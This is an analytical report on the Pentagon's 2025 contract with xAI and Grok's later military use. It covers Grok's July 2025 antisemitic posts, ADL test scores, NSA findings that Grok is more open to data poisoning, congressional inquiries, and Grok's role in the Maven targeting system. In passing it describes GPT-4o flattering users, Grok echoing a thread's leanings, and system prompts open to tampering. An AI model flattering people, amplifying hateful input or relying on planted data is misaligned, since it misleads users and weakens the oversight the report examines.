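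Some products xAI advertised also weaken the separation from X. Its announcement promised government customers Deep Search, a tool that collects material from the web before the model answers. Grok 4's search for its own surname had just shown the risk of doing this. Even if an official used Grok outside X, its search might retrieve X threads. If training on X is one of Grok's main attractions, as the *Washington Examiner* suggests, a buyer cannot count that as an advantage and also assume that nothing from X will affect the government's version.

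Military work can also involve ugly text. An intelligence analyst might ask a model to summarize a year of posts from an extremist forum, which is a reasonable use and quite close to the conditions in which Grok failed. A custom model with a sound prompt might handle this well. The Department could run a fairly simple test by giving the government version the threads from 8 July, along with similar material, and seeing what it writes. xAI said it had simulated those threads to check its own fix. Neither the Department nor xAI said, when announcing the contract, whether the Department had run such a test before the award.

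The argument is a sound reason not to infer military failures directly from the posts, but it does not show that the government version was safe. Khlaaf's objection still applies, because someone at the company, or an intruder, can also change a separate prompt.

### Other developers' models fail too

xAI was not the only supplier with an embarrassing record. In February 2024 Google suspended its Gemini model's pictures of people after it drew racially diverse soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it, because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse their worst impulses. OpenAI's own checks had missed the problem. That failure resembles xAI's in an important way: a company changed a product that millions of people used, and its tests before release did not catch the effect.

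If one such episode disqualified a supplier, the Department would soon have no suppliers left. Such a rule would also give companies a reason to hide their failures. On this view, the Department should hold all four companies to the same tests and drop any model that fails.

Critics can accept all of this and still object to xAI, because Grok had already failed in a similar way in May, and the trouble may not have ended with xAI's repair in July. The *Washington Examiner* reports that days after engineers first took Grok offline, it was still making veiled threats of sexual assault against Will Stancil, a commentator who often clashes with right-wing users of X. When xAI announced the contract, Stancil complained that Grok's account had been silent for nearly 48 hours after this second round. If that is right, the Department announced the award while xAI was still dealing with the failure.

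The companies also differ in what they tell their customers. DefenseScoop noted in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed new safeguards because their models were approaching the point where they might help someone produce biological or chemical weapons. Those disclosures are alarming, but they let a buyer ask questions and plan for the risk. xAI had published no safety test results for Grok 4.

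The right answer to this argument is to give every model the same tests, though the results may differ. A letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the National Security Agency reviewed Grok and found security concerns that did not apply to other models. The review came too late to show what the Department should have known in July 2025, but it does show that other models' failures are not enough to determine whether Grok was an acceptable risk.

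### What the timing shows

The Department almost certainly chose xAI before Grok praised Hitler, although the announcement came six days after the worst posts. Critics often cite that gap as if the choice had followed the posts. xAI registered as a contractor on 1 July, and the CDAO had begun the program with OpenAI in June. The agreement numbers run in sequence from OpenAI through Google and Anthropic to xAI, which fits the former official's claim that xAI was a late addition, though one of the four companies would have had the last number in any case.

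The date of signature matters more than the date of selection, but it is not public. If the Department signed before 8 July, the posts could not have influenced its decision, and it would be unfair to say that officials overlooked them. Critics would have to rely on what was known by then, chiefly the incidents of February and May. Even with a signed agreement worth $2 million, the Department did not have to issue a press release about xAI that Monday. It could have delayed the announcement, postponed any work with Grok, or said publicly that it would examine what had happened before going further.

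It seems more likely that the Department signed after the posts. OpenAI's agreement has a start date of 16 June, the day the Department announced it, while xAI's has a start date of 15 July, the day after its announcement. If officials signed at about that time, they committed the money when the posts were already world news. Either they considered the posts and decided that the risk was acceptable, which would be defensible if they had evidence for it, or nobody raised the matter, which would be a failure of ordinary care even if xAI was the right choice.

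The Department had less than one full working day to check xAI's explanation, which the company published over the weekend before the Monday announcement.

A delay would have done little harm. The Department had given OpenAI its award a month before the others, so the four companies did not have to start together. Google and Anthropic could have gone ahead on 14 July while officials questioned xAI for a few weeks. Defenders might answer that this would have punished one company for a public scandal before anyone had shown that the scandal affected the product on offer. But a short pause is a mild measure that a supplier confident in its explanation should be able to accept.

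Members of Congress have asked the Department whether it looked into the posts. Friedman's group asked in July 2025 if it had audited Grok since the incident. Six senators asked in a February 2026 letter, published by the Office of Senator Ossoff, whether it had reviewed the earlier incidents before Hegseth's January announcement and whether it had compared Grok with other models. Warren asked in March whether Grok had gone through any test and evaluation. The Department is not known to have replied publicly to any of these letters. It may have replied privately, since a Pentagon spokesperson, asked about Warren's first letter in September 2025, told DefenseScoop that the Department answers congressional correspondence "directly to the author".

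## What later evidence shows on the disputed points

In July 2025 the two sides were arguing about how Grok would behave in future, and neither had much evidence. Since then, an advocacy group has compared Grok with its rivals, a newspaper has described government reviews, and the Department has told a court how the military used the model. All these sources had an interest in the outcome or reported what others said, and nobody has published a test of the version that soldiers use.

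### Whether the July failure was a one-off

xAI traced the posts to retired instructions that served only the account on X, and it deleted them. If those instructions were the whole cause, a test a few weeks later should have found Grok about as good as its competitors at handling antisemitism. The ADL ran such a test between August and October 2025 and published the results on 28 January 2026. Grok came last of six.

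ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) reports on more than 25,000 chats with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and xAI. The chats covered 37 topics in three areas: classic slanders against Jews, hostility to Zionists or Zionism, and extremist theories from across the political spectrum. Researchers presented this material to each model through survey questions, open-ended requests, longer conversations, documents to summarize and images to interpret. Human and AI evaluators then judged whether the model had recognized a harmful or false theory and argued against it.

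Anthropic's Claude scored highest in the ADL's ranking of six chatbots on detecting antisemitism, with 80 points out of 100. The ADL's announcement gave no other scores. Gizmodo's *The CEO of the ADL Said Elon Musk Is the ‘Henry Ford* reports a score of 21 for Grok, and The Algemeiner's *ADL Ranks Grok as the Worst AI Chatbot at Detecting Antisemitism* lists the other four chatbots' scores as 57, 50, 49 and 31.

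In the ADL's tests, Grok did almost perfectly when a survey question asked about a prejudice directly, but it scored zero on five of the fifteen tests (presumably the three subject areas in each of the five forms). So the model can reject a slander when someone asks about it outright, but often fails to when the slander is part of another task. xAI described a similar problem in July, when it said Grok had reinforced whatever leanings a thread already had. But xAI had deleted the instructions it blamed by the time of the ADL's tests, and the researchers wrote as ordinary users rather than provocateurs. Those instructions are therefore unlikely to have been the only problem.

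Grok could have scored 21 without still praising Hitler. The ADL gave credit for rebutting antisemitic ideas, so a model could lose points for summarizing an antisemitic tract accurately without a rebuttal, which an intelligence analyst might want it to do. Some of the failures were worse. The ADL found that models supplied their own arguments for the theory that Jews control the financial system. A third of the subject matter concerned hostility to Zionism, and people disagree about when that is antisemitic.

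The six models did worst, on average, at summarizing documents, which is one of the first office tasks an official would give a chatbot. Because the whole group shared this weakness, the result supports testing every supplier more than it supports excluding xAI.

The ADL's chief executive, Jonathan Greenblatt, compared Musk admiringly to Henry Ford in 2022, and the group defended Musk in January 2025 after he made gestures that looked like Nazi salutes. Musk has accused the ADL of trying to kill Twitter and, later, of hating Christians. Given its defense of him in January, the ADL was not obviously looking for a reason to condemn him, though it did choose the topics and the scoring.

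The ADL warned that its results "capture a moment in time". It tested widely available models, so the index does not cover the government version of Grok or anything xAI released after October 2025.

By the time the index came out, xAI was in another scandal. In early 2026 people used Grok to make sexual images of real people, and some of the images showed children. In her March letter to Hegseth, Warren (2026) cites researchers' estimate of more than three million sexual images, over 23,000 of them of children. State attorneys general and several allied governments opened investigations. On 27 July 2026, xAI sued to block a Minnesota law against AI "nudification". The Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion* (2026) quotes the company's defense that its image tool has innocent uses, such as making dinosaur coloring pages for kindergarten.

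These images are relevant to xAI's claim that July was an isolated incident. They came from a feature that xAI offered to the public, which produced millions of them before the company got the problem under control. Anyone who had accepted the explanation about old code in July had less reason by January to trust xAI's checks before release. The images provide no evidence about antisemitism, however, and an officer who wants a logistics report will not run into the same problem.

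### What government reviewers found

In July 2025, critics could only infer that Grok was less safe than its rivals. On 27 February 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that government officials had reached a similar view. According to the article, a classified National Security Agency review found security concerns particular to Grok, and people who had examined Grok in a government setting said recent testing showed it was more susceptible than other models to "data poisoning". Warren quoted the article repeatedly in her letter two weeks later.

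Khlaaf had warned in 2025 of this danger, that an attacker could plant false material for a model to learn from or read. An intelligence service could do this to shape what another country's analysts see without breaking into their computers. Khlaaf's warning covered all the commercial models, but the Journal's sources said that Grok was worse than the others. This may be partly because of Grok's close connection to X, where anyone can post, but the reviewers' reasons are not public.

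The Journal also reported that the Department's chief of responsible AI had circulated memos warning about Grok's safety, and stepped down partly out of concern that safety had become "an afterthought" in the push to expand AI. A resignation is better evidence than an anonymous remark because the person gives up a position, but this official's complaint was at least as much about the Department's haste as about Grok.

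In her letter, Warren also names the General Services Administration among the agencies with concerns, but she gives no details and asks Hegseth to supply them. Any doubts the agency's staff already had did not stop it from offering Grok to the rest of the government in September 2025.

The public learned all of this secondhand. The review is classified, the people who described the tests are anonymous, and nobody has said how large the gap between Grok and the other models was. Warren, who had been criticizing xAI's contract for months, chose the most damaging passages. Still, the National Security Agency, unlike the OpenAI and Anthropic researchers who criticized Grok 4, does not compete with xAI.

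The findings also concern planted data and the security of military systems, a different danger from the one that made the news in July 2025. They do not directly support Schumer's inference from the posts, and they are much closer to the worries of Khlaaf and Shanahan about testing.

The Department still approved Grok later for sensitive but unclassified data. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by the end of August 2026 Grok had cleared Impact Level 5, the Department's standard for cloud systems that hold such data. OpenAI's ChatGPT also cleared it. The standard mainly covers protecting data from outsiders, and a model on a well-protected server can still rely on a false document it is given. The approval and the reviewers' warning may therefore both be correct.

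Warren also feared that Grok would leak what officials typed into it. She pointed out that hundreds of thousands of users' private Grok conversations had appeared in Google search results in August 2025. Those conversations came from the consumer product, and using a separate government system with the right approval is a reasonable way to address the risk.

### What Congress learned

Hegseth's announcement in January 2026 that Grok would join the Department's networks set off a new round of letters. Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, wrote to him in February with five Democratic colleagues. *Sen. Ossoff, Colleagues Launch Inquiry into Department of Defense’s Use of AI*, from Ossoff's office, quotes the senators as troubled by the plan because of Grok's record of Holocaust denial, racism and fake pornography. They dated Grok's doubts about the Holocaust to the summer of 2025,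 but Grok had expressed them in May, under a different faulty prompt. The letter therefore merged two incidents that would have been more revealing if described separately.

Warren's letter of 15 March was narrower and more demanding. Nearly all of her ten questions were about Grok, not AI in general, and she wanted answers by 30 March. Among other things, she asked for:

- the agreement that let Grok into classified systems, and the Department's communications with Musk and xAI about it;
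- the safeguards against leaks and poisoned data;
- any steps the Department had required in response to the concerns of the two agencies and of its former chief of responsible AI;
- the protections against mistaken targeting, if Grok was to have a part in critical operations;
- a description of any test and evaluation that Grok had gone through.

A description of the tests, even without the results, would settle much of the argument about the award, because it would show whether the Department had followed Shanahan's advice.

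On 1 May the Department announced agreements to put technology from eight companies on its classified networks: SpaceX (which by then owned xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. On 6 July Warren (2026) was still asking Hegseth for information. She complained that the Department had disclosed almost nothing about the terms except that they allowed all "lawful operational use", and objected to its "continued refusal" to answer Congress or the public. She noted that the only evidence of success the Department had offered was that 1.3 million employees had tried its AI tools within five months.

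Warren did not say in her July letter whether the Department had answered her earlier questions about Grok. She asked how the terms xAI accepted in February differed from those of 1 May, but cited a news report for the February deal, so the Department had probably not sent her the agreement. She also asked what internal testing the Department does to compare the accuracy of different companies' models, so she still lacked even a general answer on testing four months after her first letter.

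The Department has also not said publicly whether Musk can change the government version's answers on his own, the question Friedman's group asked first, in July 2025. The corporate arrangement has changed since then, and the Department now lists the supplier as Starshield AI, after SpaceX's brand for government business. But Musk also runs SpaceX, so the new name does not show who can edit the system prompt.

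In her July letter, Warren asked, among other things, whether the Department used AI at any stage of selecting targets. Its AI chief had already described such use under oath three weeks earlier, in a lawsuit about air pollution.

### What the military used Grok for

xAI signed the agreement for classified systems on 23 February 2026, and the American attack on Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February, according to The Washington Times (2026). The public learned of Grok's part in the war in June. The civil rights organization NAACP had sued xAI in April over gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, that power its data center Colossus 2. On 15 June the Justice Department asked the court to let it join the case and end it. In support it filed a sworn statement by Cameron Stanley, the Department's chief digital and artificial intelligence officer.

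Common Dreams reported that Stanley said the military relies on "derivatives" of xAI's commercial products called the Grok Gov Model. The model runs inside the Maven Smart System, the military's AI-assisted targeting platform. Stanley credited the technology with enabling American forces to fire more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets within 96 hours.

Press accounts differ on what enabled the strikes. Fields (2026) credits Grok in *Pentagon AI chief*. The news agency AFP, in a report carried by Space War as *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, says that Maven enabled them and that Stanley praised Grok for greater "operational efficiency". AFP's reading is more likely, because Stanley's sentence ends by calling the strikes a testament to the efficiency that Grok made possible, which would be odd to add if Grok were already its subject.

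The dates also suggest a limited role for Grok. If the 96 hours were the first four days of the war, the military had less than a week between signing the agreement and using Grok in a major operation, unless engineers had started earlier. Maven had first run on Anthropic's Claude, and *The Washington Times* mentions Claude among the tools the military has used to generate targets. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, credits Maven with helping to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before the platform existed. That gain came from the whole system, including its data feeds and operators, and how much Grok contributed is unknown.

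Stanley also listed less dramatic uses: military planning, writing and condensing reports, forecasting supply needs, managing personnel and moving medical supplies. He included "red-teaming analysis" of enemy positions, or arguing the other side's case to find weak points in one's own. These uses resemble the tasks defenders of the award had in mind in 2025.

The statement is good evidence that the military used Grok in the war, since a senior official swore to it, but poor evidence that Grok worked well. The Justice Department wanted to protect a power plant, so it had a strong reason to make Grok sound indispensable. E&E News' *Trump DOJ supports Musk-owned data center in suit by NAACP* quotes the department's argument that Grok's availability is "a matter of paramount national security" because only three models are suitable for critical work on the Secret and Top Secret networks. Stanley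 also heads the office that gave xAI its contract in 2025, so he was vouching for his own office's choice.

In *Grok helped strike 2,000 targets at Iran*, Stanciuc (2026) was alarmed that the government had disclosed Grok's role in the bombing to keep a data center running rather than to inform the public. In Earthjustice's *Trump Administration Attempts Massive Power Grab in Defense of Musk’s xAI*, the plaintiffs' lawyers denied that the case had anything to do with national security. But the lawyers were also trying to win the case, and Stanley's account of the strikes is hard to dismiss as pure invention.

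On 19 October, Judge Debra Brown let the government join the NAACP's lawsuit against xAI but ruled that the Clean Air Act gives it no power to end such a suit over the plaintiffs' objection, as The Dispute Index explains in *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). She therefore did not have to decide how useful Grok was. On 30 October she refused xAI's own request to dismiss the case, rejecting its argument that its turbines were "mobile" and so needed no air permits, as Stan (2026) reports in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. The court has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

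The figure of 2,000 targets measures speed and does not show how many of the targets were correct. One strike in the war hit a school that outdated American databases still listed as a military site. A preliminary military investigation blamed officers who had relied on obsolete data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, and the account in *The Washington Times* does not connect the error to Grok. But a language model would need to catch such errors to make targeting safer as well as faster. A model that accepts whatever text it receives, as Grok did on X, would repeat them.

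On 31 August 2026 the Department added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, an internal website that had offered only Google's Gemini since December 2025. More than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors can now use it. TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models for 'warfighter needs'* reports 1.7 million active users, nearly all of whom must have come for Gemini. It also quotes the Department's examples of work for Grok, which are market research for purchasing staff and supply-chain management. The Department had used Grok in war six months before it gave ordinary staff access, roughly the reverse of the order Shanahan had advised.

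The case for having several suppliers now looks stronger, though not quite in the way its defenders expected. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. The Department responded by declaring the company a "supply-chain risk" and ordering staff to remove its products. In late August a federal judge called that designation illegal and baseless. During the dispute, the Department could turn to xAI, OpenAI and Google. Warren saw a drawback, citing reports that officials hoped the new agreements would push Anthropic to give up its limits. If so, suppliers with fewer scruples make it harder for a company like Anthropic to keep its limits.

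No public evidence shows whether the military version of Grok has produced anything like the posts of July 2025. Members of the public saw those posts within minutes and took screenshots. A similar answer on a classified network would reach a few people with security clearances, who could not lawfully post it anywhere. The Department has not published error records for its classified systems or GenAI.mil.
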